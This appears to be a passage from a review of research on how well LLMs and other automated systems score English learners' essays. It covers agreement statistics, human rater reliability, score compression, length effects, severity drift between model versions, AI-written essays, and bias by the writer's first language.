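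In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) asked three LLMs, including GPT-4.1, to score 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. When they asked only for an overall score, it correlated strongly with the raters' marks for particular qualities such as logic and complexity. A high correlation on "logic" can therefore come from a program that doesn't assess logic. So they gave each LLM a harder test, which was to identify the qualities in which a learner was weaker or stronger than her own average. The LLMs tended to be better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses, but the raters were better at finding strengths.

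Other L2 results are less encouraging than the Turkish one. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, a conference paper, covers 1,244 essays by non-native writers from a Cambridge collection. ChatGPT-4o's overall scores correlated with the human scores at 0.58. The intraclass correlation, which measures agreement among several raters, was 0.54 for the humans, ChatGPT-4o and a small Gemma model together. The public Cambridge set of that size consists of scripts from the First Certificate exam, according to *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026). People who take the same exam tend to be of similar ability, which lowers correlations, so the 0.58 may be lower than it would be for a group of mixed ability.

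Suhan and Wolf (2026), in *A Comparative Study of the Human, Automated Scoring Model, and GPT-4 Ratings*, prompted GPT-4 in two ways to score 1,908 responses to three tasks in TOEFL Junior, an ETS test for young learners. They compared the results with scores from human raters and from the program the test already uses. GPT-4's performance depended on the measure, the type of task and the version of the test. This inconsistency is a problem for a testing programme, which has to offer every candidate the same standard, whichever version she sits.

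*Evaluating the consistency between human raters and three AI systems* (*Assessing Writing*, 2026) compared ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5), Copilot (GPT-4o) and Gemini 2.5 Pro with trained raters on 92 argumentative essays by Korean ninth-graders. Each chatbot marked the essays after seeing several examples. All three gave higher marks than the raters, with less spread. The chatbots agreed well with one another, as did the raters, but agreement between the two groups was only moderate. The study is small, and if the pupils wrote in Korean, its results apply to first-language writing. Still, they suggest that asking a second chatbot is a poor way for a teacher to check the first one's mark.

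### Models released in 2026

The evidence that newer models mark essays better is patchy so far. None of the 18 open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested in late 2026 reached a QWK of 0.70 when working from the rubric alone. The best managed 0.604 and half were below about 0.48, while two human raters agree at 0.745 on the same collection. Larger and newer models did not reliably do better. GLM-5.3 scored 0.50, but the version before it scored 0.60.

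Anthropic's leading models did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.748 and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.734, about the same as the agreement between two human raters. But Rangel and Davalos tested these models on only 50 essays, so the plausible range for Fable 5.1 runs from 0.59 to 0.85. Its true agreement with human scores could be higher than that between two human raters, or only about as high as the best open-weight model's. The writers were also American school pupils in general, not specifically L2 learners.

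The best 2026 evidence on L2 writing comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), in which three fast, low-priced LLMs marked a sample of the ELLIPSE learner essays on each criterion separately. GPT-5.6 Luna exactly matched the human label 14 per cent of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 15 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 30 per cent. Human raters matched one another 51 per cent of the time.

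Those figures are surprisingly low, but scoring conventions may explain part of the gap. Each ELLIPSE essay had two raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded the average of the two marks to a whole level, with halves going up. Almost half of the averages fell halfway between levels. If one rater gave a 3 and the other a 4, the label became a 4, and a model that answered 3 was counted wrong even though it agreed with one rater. The models also read a rewritten rubric with no sample essays, while the raters had the project's own instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the LLMs marked lower than people did on most of their test sets. Unwritten habits among the raters could explain this.

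The gap also appeared in QWK, which penalises near misses less than large ones. Four automated judges (the three LLMs and a cheaper program called Jev, which picks from fixed answers) averaged a QWK of 0.18 with the human labels, compared with 0.50 for the raters and 0.38 among the four judges. Like the three chatbots in Korea, they agreed with one another more than with people. One program, Perplexity's Decider, did reach the raters' level of exact agreement, matching the labels 51 per cent of the time in one of its modes. Decider is an open-weight LLM that its makers fine-tuned to return probabilities for fixed answers.

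Some human marking can remove much of the disagreement between machine and human scores. Rangel and Davalos averaged the marks of the three best models and combined the average with the length of the essay. They then used 100 human-scored essays to find the cutoffs that turn this result into a score on the human scale. The QWK rose to 0.758, slightly above the QWK between two human raters. In one run, all three models gave a 610-word essay a 3, and the formula raised it to a 4. The human score was 5. A 300-word essay with the same three marks would have stayed at 3.

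Essay length accounted for much of the agreement with human scores. Length alone, fitted to the same 100 essays, reached a QWK of 0.688, higher than every open-weight model working from the rubric, while the three models without length reached 0.621. Rangel and Davalos use length to check how much of a high QWK a word count could have achieved, and do not recommend it for scoring consequential tests.

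The newest models have therefore changed the answer less than one might expect. The strongest may already match a human rater when given only a rubric, but Rangel and Davalos tested them on only 50 essays, and neither 2026 comparison tested them on a large set of L2 writing.

### How far two people agree

When a machine and a rater disagree, the rater can be wrong. Gayed's model placed two essays two bands higher than the raters did. Both read as competent writing, and both break off mid-sentence. The raters may have seen a different version, had a reason for the low score that the surviving text doesn't show, or made a mistake.

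Bannò and colleagues had unusually good data on how much raters differ, because 80 trained raters had scored all 140 essays. Agreement on the overall score was 0.297 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. A testing company's regular team would presumably agree more, because the 80 raters came from many occupations and language backgrounds, and alpha counts a consistently harsh rater as disagreeing even if she ranks the essays as everyone else does. Alpha rose to 0.579 when the researchers kept only the 12 raters who marked consistently on every quality. Picking one of those 12 at random for each essay gave scores that correlated at 0.775 with the adjusted average of all 12. That correlation is slightly inflated, since each rater's own marks went into the average.

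This puts a limit on how well any machine can appear to do. Uto makes the standard assumption in testing theory that a rater's score is the essay's true score plus a random error. The true score is the average that the essay would get from a very large pool of raters. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from true differences between essays. If half of the variance comes from error, the reliability is 0.50, and two raters' scores will correlate at 0.50.

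Even a machine that always gave the true score would not correlate perfectly with a human rater, because the rater makes errors. The highest possible correlation is the square root of the reliability of the rater's scores, so with a reliability of 0.50 the machine would correlate at only 0.71 with one rater. It would still agree with each rater better than the raters agree with each other, because each comparison would include one person's errors instead of two people's.

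Averaging two raters' scores raises the limit because their errors partly cancel out, which halves the error variance. With a true variance of 0.50 and an error variance of 0.25, the reliability is 0.50 / 0.75, or 0.67, and the limit is its square root, 0.82. Uto shows that QWK has almost the same limit when the machine's scores have the same average and spread as the human scores.

Uto also calculated a second, lower figure, the QWK that another human rater would probably achieve against the average of the first two. It is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here √(0.50 × 0.67), or 0.58. He calculated these limits for two public collections, ASAP, which contains American students' essays, and ELLIPSE, in which two raters drawn at random from a team of 26 scored each essay.

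| QWK, averaged over questions or criteria | ASAP | ELLIPSE (English learners) |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 0.754 | 0.501 |
| BERT model | 0.752 | 0.538 |
| Stronger published system | 0.817 | 0.685 |
| Expected of one more human rater | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Perfect machine | 0.926 | 0.816 |

In the ELLIPSE column, the BERT model agreed with the human scores better than the two human raters agreed with each other (0.538 to 0.501), but an additional human rater would probably have done better than the model. Beating the human pair is therefore a weaker result than it sounds. The stronger system, at 0.685, did better than one rater but was still well short of perfect. Its developers divided the essays between training and testing differently from Uto, so the comparison is approximate.

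Uto checked the limits with simulated data, where he knew the true scores. When two simulated raters were so erratic that their QWK with each other was only 0.48, a machine reporting the exact true scores had a QWK of 0.80 with their rounded average, close to the 0.81 his formula had predicted.

The calculation assumes that raters err independently. If they share a bias, averaging their scores doesn't remove it, and Uto warns that the real limit may then be lower than his formula gives. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French language certification, found that programs agreed with the reference scores better than human raters did on every measure. But on the essays where people disagreed most, the programs still relied on linguistic features, while the raters appeared to use other information as well, so the study suggests combining the two.

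### Estimating accuracy against the true score

A QWK of 0.60 may be poor on a collection with careful raters and good on one with inconsistent raters, so comparing systems across collections by QWK alone is risky. Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) deals with this by estimating how well the machine predicts an essay's true score instead of the score one rater gave. PRMSE is 1 for a machine that predicts every true score exactly, and 0 for one that does no better than giving every essay the average true score.

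We can't observe an essay's true score, but we can estimate rater error from a set of essays that each have two human scores. Suppose the variance of each rater's scores is 1.0 and the average squared difference between the two raters' scores is 0.6. Each rater contributes half of that 0.6, so one rater's error variance is 0.3 and the variance of the true scores is 0.7.

Suppose next that the average squared gap between the machine and one rater is 0.5. The rater's errors account for 0.3 of it, which leaves 0.2 for the machine. The PRMSE is 1 − 0.2 / 0.7, or 0.71. By the same calculation, a single rater would get 1 − 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.57, and the average of two raters would get 0.79. This machine is more accurate than one rater but less accurate than the average of two.

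PRMSE can be a stricter measure than QWK. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) reports both statistics for LLMs marking school mathematics answers. GPT-5 did very well on both, with a QWK of 0.951 and a PRMSE of 0.946. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had a QWK of 0.808, which most testers would call strong, but its PRMSE was only 0.730, meaning that its scores failed to predict more than a quarter of the variation in the true scores.

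The true score in this calculation is only the raters' average opinion. In the American school essays that Rangel and Davalos studied, human scores correlated at 0.73 with the number of words. If the whole pool of raters gives too much credit for length, that error becomes part of the true score, and a machine that copies it gets a higher PRMSE.

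## What kinds of mistakes do the systems make?

Gayed's fine-tuned model and the ETS raters put 2,687 of the 12,100 TOEFL essays in different bands. In 1,696 of those cases, the raters had scored the essay low or high and the model put it in the middle band. A testing programme can correct some kinds of error with a simple arithmetic adjustment, but the same adjustment makes other kinds worse and doesn't help when the essay isn't the learner's own work.

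### Scores squeezed towards the middle

Gayed's model moved scores toward the middle, which testers call score compression. It rated 42.3 per cent of the low-band essays and 27.0 per cent of the high-band essays as medium. Overall, it rated 60.1 per cent of the essays as medium, compared with 54.3 per cent for the raters.

Compression occurs because many scoring models learn by minimising the average squared gap between their scores and the human ones. Suppose a model can't distinguish an excellent essay from a group of training essays, of which raters gave 30 per cent a 3, 50 per cent a 4 and 20 per cent a 5. Predicting 5 for the whole group would produce an average squared error of 1.7. Predicting the group's average, 3.9, cuts that to 0.49. So the model learns to predict 3.9, and a learner who deserved a 5 gets a 4.

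The less information a model gets from the text about an essay's score, the closer its predictions are to the average score for all the essays. Predictions that minimize squared error have a standard deviation equal to that of the human scores multiplied by the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.80, the predictions are only 80 per cent as spread out as the human scores.

Gayed's model learned to produce the score as text, and it reports the most probable score instead of an average. This also favours middle scores, because in doubtful cases the most probable score is a common one.

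Prompted LLMs also compress scores, although this explanation doesn't cover them because they don't learn from a set of scored essays. In Rangel and Davalos's test on American school essays, 97 per cent of the marks from the 18 open-weight models were a 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85 per cent of the human marks. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. Kimi-K2.6 compressed the scale even though its average mark was almost exactly the same as the humans'. Rangel and Davalos doubt that one training procedure is the cause, because the pattern appears in every family and size of model. They think it is strongest at the ends of the scale because the rubric gives the least guidance there.

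The systems' scores should vary somewhat less than the human scores, because rater error adds spread to the human scores. If the agreement between two raters on this collection, 0.745, is taken as the reliability of their scores, the ideal spread is the square root of that, or 0.86 times the human spread. The median model's spread was 0.62 times the human spread.

LLMs compress the scores of L2 essays too, giving weak essays higher marks than human raters do and strong essays lower marks. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026), five of six GPT and Llama models tended to do this on 1,917 essays by undergraduates learning English. A fuller rubric may not help. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), Llama 3.1 70B marked the ELLIPSE learner essays for grammar. The standard deviation was 0.69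 for the human marks, 0.54 for the model's marks when its instructions only named the traits, and 0.37 when they contained the whole rubric.

Comparisons by human score can exaggerate compression. The essays that a rater marked highest include some that the rater marked too high, so a fair second marker would give the group lower scores on average. This could explain part of Gayed's 27.0 per cent. Sunkavalli (2026) checked for this in *LLM Judges as Raters*, sorting American school essays by one human rater's score and comparing the LLMs with a second human rater. Every LLM still compressed the scores on two of the four writing tasks, but there was no compression on a third, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, a long narrative task. A school therefore can't assume that its own system does or doesn't compress scores.

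Stretching a model's scores back out to match the spread of human scores can increase their average error, because the model compresses scores partly for lack of information, and stretching adds none. Suppose the human scores have a variance of 1 and the model minimises squared error. If its scores correlate with the human scores at 0.80, stretching them raises the average squared error from 0.36 to 0.40. If the correlation is only 0.50, the error rises from 0.75 to 1.00.

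Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to set new cutoffs between the scores of the best single open-weight model. The model then gave a 5 or 6 to 53 per cent of the essays that people had scored 5 or 6, up from 9 per cent. But the share of essays it mis-scored by two points or more rose from 6.6 to 19.6 per cent. Combining three models' marks with the essay's length did better on both measures, matching 71 per cent of the high scores and missing by two points or more on only 3.2 per cent of essays.

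*MADRAG* (2026) tested LLM scoring on American essays that at least one rater had given the highest or lowest possible mark on some trait. Ordinary LLM scoring missed those marks by more than 1.5 points on average. The average error fell to about 1.0 point when several LLMs debated the score and could draw on retrieved material. Debate without the retrieved material helped much less.

### Length and polish

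The three-feature formula gave credit for extra words whether or not they added anything. Prompted LLMs do the opposite on American school essays, scoring short ones too high and long ones too low. In Rangel and Davalos's test, the median model marked the shortest fifth of the essays (up to 234 words) 0.52 points too high and the longest fifth (478 words or more) 0.78 points too low. On 36 of the 1,000 essays, at least two-thirds of the models missed the human score by two points or more. They marked 24 of those essays too low, and these had a median length of 674 words.

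Mathew and colleagues read the essays on which LLMs and human raters disagreed most. The weak essays that LLMs overrated were often readable but short, with little support for their claims, and the LLMs' comments frequently noted that the essay addressed the question. A checking program found at least one language error, usually in spelling, in every essay that human raters had given full marks. The raters had overlooked these errors, but the LLMs often pointed them out and gave lower marks. Mathew and colleagues suspect that raters forgive small errors when an argument is well developed, though they say that no existing dataset can test this.

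The pattern for length doesn't fully hold for L2 writing. Kucia and colleagues correlated word counts with the scores given by human raters and by Llama 3.1 70B on three collections.

| Collection | Human scores and length | Llama scores and length |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (American school essays) | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS (learners of English) | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE (learners of English) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

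On the learners' essays, the model relied on length at least as much as the raters did. The raters' reliance on length varies far more than the model's, so whether an LLM gives "too little" credit for length depends mostly on which raters it is compared with. The type of mark may also matter, since the American essays have a single overall mark, while the learner essays have separate marks for traits such as grammar, on which a longer essay has no obvious advantage.

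It isn't clear that the systems should give less weight to length. Rangel and Davalos think that a model that did so may be closer to what the rubric describes. But a learner who writes more in the same time has often developed the argument further, and a rater who rewards that is also following the rubric.

A length correction also has to be worked out for each essay question. Rangel and Davalos fitted their combined formula on six questions and applied it to a seventh, and it usually worked. But it was less accurate than an uncorrected LLM on a question about car-free cities, which had drawn the longest essays.

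### Whether explanations match scores

A teacher might hope to spot an LLM's bad marks by their bad explanations. Mathew and colleagues had each model give a score and a short explanation, then used a second program to count the sentences that praised or criticised each trait. The explanations matched the scores on the learner essays, with mostly criticism for low scores and mostly praise for high ones.

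That is weak evidence that the scores were right, because a model that overrates a thin essay will also praise it. The models also differed in which comments best predicted their scores. On one American task, the best predictor was praise for ideas for GPT-4.1 and criticism of spelling, punctuation and other conventions for GPT-3.5.

An LLM that gives the same score as a human examiner may not give similar reasons. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven LLMs mark emails written in Chinese by 30 American college students. They measured how similar each LLM's explanation was to a certified examiner's, on a scale where 1 means the same. For six of the seven LLMs, the average similarity was slightly higher when the two scores were a point apart than when they matched. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.62 when they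 were a point apart and 0.57 when they matched. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that the explanations were more alike when the scores matched.

With 30 emails, these differences could easily be due to chance. They still give a teacher no reason to think a mark is correct because its explanation sounds sensible.

### Harshness, halo and new versions

Sunkavalli tested whether LLMs share the well-known faults of human raters. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and the rules for judging them before collecting the data. This practice, called pre-registration, stops a researcher from choosing the analysis that gives the most striking result.

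In an audit of more than 110,000 scoring events, twelve LLMs from four companies scored 2,377 essays, usually three times each. Of these, 977 were Brazilian practice essays for the ENEM, a national school exam whose essay is marked from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were by American school students. Neither collection consists of second-language writing, and several of the models now have newer versions, so the audit is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes LLMs can make than of how large a current system's errors would be.

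The largest error was in how harshly the models marked. On the same Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below them. Yet the two models' correlations with the human scores were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.53.

On the American essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient LLM was 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while two trained raters differed by about 1 per cent. Comparing the extremes of 11 models with the gap between two people is a little unfair, but by standard deviation, a fairer measure, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the LLMs as between the raters. The Brazilian human scores are less reliable because they come from websites that correct practice essays. It is therefore uncertain how harsh each model was compared with a trained examiner, but this doesn't affect the 219-point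 gap between the models.

Having the same model score an essay several times doesn't help much. One or two runs gave a stable score, and averaging more runs brought it no closer to the human mark. On three of the four American tasks, even the best LLM's scores were further from a trained rater's than a second trained rater's were.

Sunkavalli also expected adjusting for severity to change which LLM agreed best with people. Any change was no larger than chance would produce, but the test could only have detected changes of about 0.11 or more in QWK.

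The result is less clear for halo, in which one impression affects the marks for every trait. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remains between a marker's trait scores after allowing for the essay's quality and the marker's severity. In the planned comparison, the LLMs averaged 0.264 on the Brazilian essays and trained raters averaged 0.148 on American ones. This suggests more halo in the LLMs, but the two groups marked different essays with different rubrics.

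When Sunkavalli compared LLMs and human raters on the same American essays, the result reversed, and the LLMs showed less halo. The median LLM had a halo of 0.19 on one task, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 on the other, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the question as open, partly because the second comparison was not in the original plan. So the general impression that seemed to affect GPT-4o's marks for the Turkish emails may affect human raters' marks at least as much.

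A practical way to reduce halo is to mark each trait in a separate request. When six of the cheaper LLMs did this instead of marking all five traits at once, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The method requires five requests per essay instead of one.

Updating to a newer model was a more serious problem. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and how harshly they scored changed in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The smallest change, between two versions of Claude Opus, was 19 points. The direction wasn't predictable even within a model family, since the previous Sonnet update had raised scores by 45 points.

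If a school upgraded from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between the autumn and spring essays, a class whose writing hadn't changed would appear to have dropped by 133 points. One model became unavailable halfway through the study, when its provider restricted access. All the models ran on one hosting service, so some of the change in scores might come from the service rather than the models.

In four of the five pairs in the audit, QWK, which measures agreement with human raters, changed along with severity. This contradicts Sunkavalli's prediction of "silent drift", in which an update changes severity but not QWK, so a programme monitoring only QWK would notice nothing.

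Checking severity directly is still more efficient. A programme can keep a fixed set of essays and score them again with each new version of the system. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86 per cent of the time, and the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100. This check also shows how much to add to or subtract from the scores, which a drop in QWK doesn't.

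### Removing a steady offset

If a model is consistently too harsh, a programme can have people mark a sample of essays, then add the average gap between their scores and the model's to every machine score. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many essays it takes to be reasonably sure that a gap exists. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 70B, their best model, on the two collections of learner essays. Both use a scale of 1 to 5, and the instructions gave only the names of the traits. A range in the last column means that the results differed between two parts of the same collection.

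| Trait | Average gap from human mark | QWK | Essays needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (ELLIPSE) | −1.04 | 0.203 | 5 |
| Conventions (ELLIPSE) | −1.05 | 0.219 | 5 |
| Cohesion (ELLIPSE) | −0.12 | 0.566 | 70–85 |
| Language (DREsS) | −0.50 | 0.458 | 10–20 |
| Organisation (DREsS) | −0.24 | 0.393 | 25–525 |
| Content (DREsS) | +0.18 | 0.391 | 95–100 |

The number depends on how large the average gap is compared with how much the gap varies from essay to essay. A rough formula is

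n = (1.96 × s / gap)²

where s is the standard deviation of the individual gaps. For content, the average gap is 0.18. If s is 0.9, the formula gives 96 essays, close to what Kucia and colleagues found. For grammar, with a gap of 1.04 and an s of 0.7, it gives about two, and five was the smallest sample they tried.

It takes fewer essays to detect the model's bias on language traits because it scores those traits harshly in nearly every essay. Kucia and colleagues suggest that it concentrates on formal correctness, while human raters are more lenient if the message is clear. Their instructions to the model also left out the writers' age and level, so it may have applied the standard of an ideal native speaker. On content and organisation, the model scores some essays too high and others too low. These errors mostly cancel out, leaving a small average gap that is hard to detect.

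The model's content marks agreed only moderately with the raters', even though the average gap was just 0.18. Adding or subtracting 0.18 would barely change the agreement, because the errors varied from essay to essay. This kind of correction is most useful for grammar, where the consistent part of the error is large.

Detecting a gap also takes far fewer essays than measuring it accurately. With five essays and an s of 0.7, the estimate of the grammar gap could easily be 0.6 too high or too low, so a programme might add 0.5 or 1.6 when it should add 1.04. To estimate the gap to within 0.1, it would need about 190 essays.

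Sunkavalli tested corrections of this kind on the Brazilian essays. Without correction, the typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Using ten human-marked essays reduced it to 167, which was most of the improvement, and using a hundred reduced it to 160. Adjusting the spread as well as the average with the hundred essays reduced it to 154, so most of the error remained.

The effect was larger at a cut score of 600. Sunkavalli's example was Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap models. Judged against the human scores, it wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays before correction. After correction with a hundred essays, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. That is a great improvement, but about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

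An offset measured in one setting may also be wrong in another. When Sunkavalli had the LLMs give the Brazilian essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, the severity of some models changed by more than half a standard deviation, so a new rubric or model version needs a new sample. A single correction also works only if the offset is the same for speakers of every first language, and in Gayed's data it was not.

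### Essays that are not the learner's own answer

All of these corrections assume that the learner wrote the essay in response to the question. A program that counts errors tends to give high scores to copied passages, just as the three-feature formula favoured the learner with memorised sentences. An off-topic essay can also score well if the program gives little weight to content, as the 2006 version of e-rater did. Some people write essays to mislead a scorer. In *AI-assisted Writing* (2026), Hao of ETS says that scoring systems typically screen out off-topic, repetitive and memorised responses before scoring.

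AI-written essays are harder to screen out because they are fluent, original in wording and on topic. *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,000 essays that ten LLMs wrote on two GRE questions. E-rater and professional GRE raters, who didn't know that any of the essays came from AI, scored them from 0 to 6. The table shows the average scores for five of the ten LLMs.

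| Model that wrote the essays | Human raters | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater gave higher average scores than human raters did to the essays from all ten models. The difference was largest for the oldest Llama model. Human raters gave 78 per cent of its essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave 78.5 per cent a 4 or more.

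Zhong and colleagues attribute this to AI text that is almost free of language errors but shallow in meaning. E-rater's weights are based on essays by people, whose accurate grammar and clear organisation usually go with good reasoning, but in AI-written essays they often don't. Even the oldest Llama model made fewer mistakes in mechanics and usage than the human test takers in their comparison.

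Giving a 4 to writing that trained raters consider seriously flawed is a weakness in e-rater, whoever wrote the text. Hao says the findings do not show that e-rater is flawed, only that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That is fair for the better models, since e-rater was never meant to mark their writing. The study supports Hao's recommendation that future systems give more weight to reasoning and evidence.

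The problem is somewhat different in L2 tests because, as Hao points out, grammar and usage are part of what a language test is meant to measure, while in a test of argument they are only indirect signs of quality. If a learner hands in an essay written by GPT-4o, a high language mark is accurate for the text but misrepresents the learner's ability. Human raters offer little protection against this, because they also gave GPT-4o's essays an average of 4.67, between "adequate" and "strong" on the GRE scale.

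Detection software can identify many unedited AI essays, but Zhong and colleagues expect it to do worse once a person has revised the text. Hao considers this mainly a problem for unsupervised writing, since a supervised test can keep AI writing tools out. Homework and online practice essays, which teachers are most likely to mark with a chatbot, don't have that protection.

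## Does a writer's first language change the score?

In the largest published test, Gayed's fine-tuned model gave Korean and Japanese writers lower scores than German and French writers whose essays ETS raters had placed in the same band. It is harder to say whether the model was unfair to the Korean and Japanese writers.

A scoring system is biased against a group if its members get lower scores than other learners who write equally well. For example, Korean and German learners might write essays that deserve a 4, but the machine tends to give the Korean learners a 3.5 and the German learners a 4. Nobody can observe what score an essay deserves, so researchers use the human score as a stand-in and check whether essays with the same human score get similar machine scores regardless of the writer's first language.

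### Why group averages mislead

The raters put 61.2 per cent of the German speakers' TOEFL essays in the high band, compared with 17.1 per cent of the Japanese speakers' essays. A perfectly accurate machine would also give the German speakers a much higher average. That gap reflects who took the test in 2006 and 2007 and how well they wrote English, so it isn't evidence of bias.

Researchers often compare machine and human scores using the standardised mean difference (SMD). They subtract a group's average human score from its average machine score and divide the result by the standard deviation of the scores. An SMD of +0.2 means that the machine scored the group a fifth of a standard deviation higher, on average, than people did.

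The SMD can still mislead when groups differ in ability, because many systems pull scores towards the middle. Suppose a machine marks every weak essay half a point too high and every strong essay half a point too low. If half of one group's essays are weak and half are strong, the errors cancel out in the group's average. If nine in ten of another group's essays are weak and the rest are strong, that group's average comes out 0.4 points too high. The machine then seems to favour the weaker group, even though it scores essays of the same quality the same way in both groups.

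The opposite mistake is more serious because it hides real unfairness. In this invented example, the machine scores Group B 0.4 points lower than Group A at both levels.

| | Error on weak essays | Error on strong essays | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (half weak, half strong) | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Group B (nine in ten weak) | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

Both groups have an average error of zero, so the standardized mean difference shows no problem. The unfairness appears only when we compare learners with the same human score.

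### Gayed's eleven languages

The TOEFL collection suits this comparison because it has 1,100 essays per first language. Gayed compared the model's scores within each of the three ETS bands. The model scored in half points up to 5, so it could give different scores to essays that raters had placed in the same band.

In every band, essays by speakers of the four European languages (German, French, Spanish and Italian) scored higher on average than essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The gap was widest among medium essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 among high essays and 0.21 among low ones. On a scale with half-point steps, a gap of 0.30 would result if six in ten East Asian writers lost half a point and the rest lost nothing.

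Gayed also calculated an offset for each language. For every essay, he took the model's score, subtracted the average for the essay's band and divided by that band's standard deviation. He then averaged the results for each language. The table shows these offsets alongside the raters' judgements and how many of the 480 training essays were by speakers of each language.

| First language | Essays that raters put in the high band | Model's offset | High-band essays that the model also put there | Training essays |
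|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 85.6% | 26 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 79.3% | 23 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 79.8% | 13 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 75.1% | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 74.4% | 9 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 70.6% | 5 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 68.6% | 7 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 57.5% | 83 |
| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 59.3% | 30 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 51.6% | 50 |
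| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 57.7% | 56 |

The languages ranked in nearly the same order in all three bands, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.96, a pattern too regular to be chance. Hindi speakers did almost as well as French speakers, and Italian speakers were in the middle, so the pattern isn't a simple divide between Europe and Asia.

If a university required a score of 4, the bottom of the high band, the model would fail 48 per cent of the Japanese speakers whom the raters had passed, but only 14 per cent of the German speakers they had passed.

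The model raised the scores of low-rated essays less often for East Asian writers than for European ones, which an audit of accuracy alone would have missed. It agreed with the raters on 79.1 per cent of the Japanese essays and 76.5 per cent of the German ones, which seems to favour the Japanese writers slightly. But among essays the raters had called low, the model kept 66.0 per cent of the East Asian essays low and only 48.3 per cent of the European ones. Of the 321 European essays in that band, it moved 164 up to medium and 2 up to high. The model looks more accurate on the East Asian essays because it raised a smaller share of the low ones.

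The offsets are relative because they are set to average zero across the 11 languages. The offset of −0.34 for Korean shows that the model scored essays by Korean speakers lower than other essays in the same band. It doesn't show whether the model scored those essays too low or essays by German speakers too high.

### Real differences or bias?

Gayed found no sign that the model scored a group badly because it had seen few of that group's essays in training. Chinese speakers had written the most training essays but had a negative offset. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number, 56 and 52, but their offsets had opposite signs. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the number of training essays and the offset was −0.43, which is in the wrong direction for this explanation and, with so few languages, could easily be chance.

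This makes it unlikely that the number of training essays caused the offset, but the training data could still be responsible. The raters who marked those 480 essays might have been harsher on speakers of some languages, or the model might have learned the offset from the huge amount of text that Google trained it on.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model's scores may reflect real differences in quality. The high band runs from 4 to 5, so if German speakers' essays tended to deserve a 5 and Korean speakers' essays a 4, an accurate model would score them differently within the band. Alternatively, the model may be biased, giving traces of the first language, such as sentence structure, typical errors or ways of organising an argument, more weight than the rubric justifies.

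Real differences in writing quality probably explain a good part of the offsets between first languages. The offsets closely follow the share of each language's essays that raters put in the high band (correlation about 0.94), as expected if groups that write better overall also write better within each band.

Rater error adds to the effect. Human marks are partly luck, and a learner with a medium mark is more likely to have been unlucky if their group usually scores high. Comparing learners with the same human mark therefore removes most, but not all, of the difference in ability between groups, and a machine that doesn't repeat the raters' mistakes will score the groups differently.

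The band counts allow a rough estimate of the size of both effects. If the human scores in each region follow a bell curve and the bands divide at 2.25 and 3.75, the European scores average about 3.6 and the East Asian scores about 3.1. Two further assumptions are that rater error accounts for a fifth of the variance in each region's scores and that the model tracks true quality exactly.

| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Gap expected from real differences |
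|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On these assumptions, real differences explain about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band. More rater error would raise the expected figures, while score compression, which this model shows, would lower them. The estimate is too rough to prove that the rest is bias, but it suggests that neither real differences nor bias alone explains the whole gap.

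Real differences between the groups also poorly explain the offsets for French and Hindi speakers. The raters put far more of the Hindi speakers' essays in the high band, yet the French speakers got the slightly higher offset.

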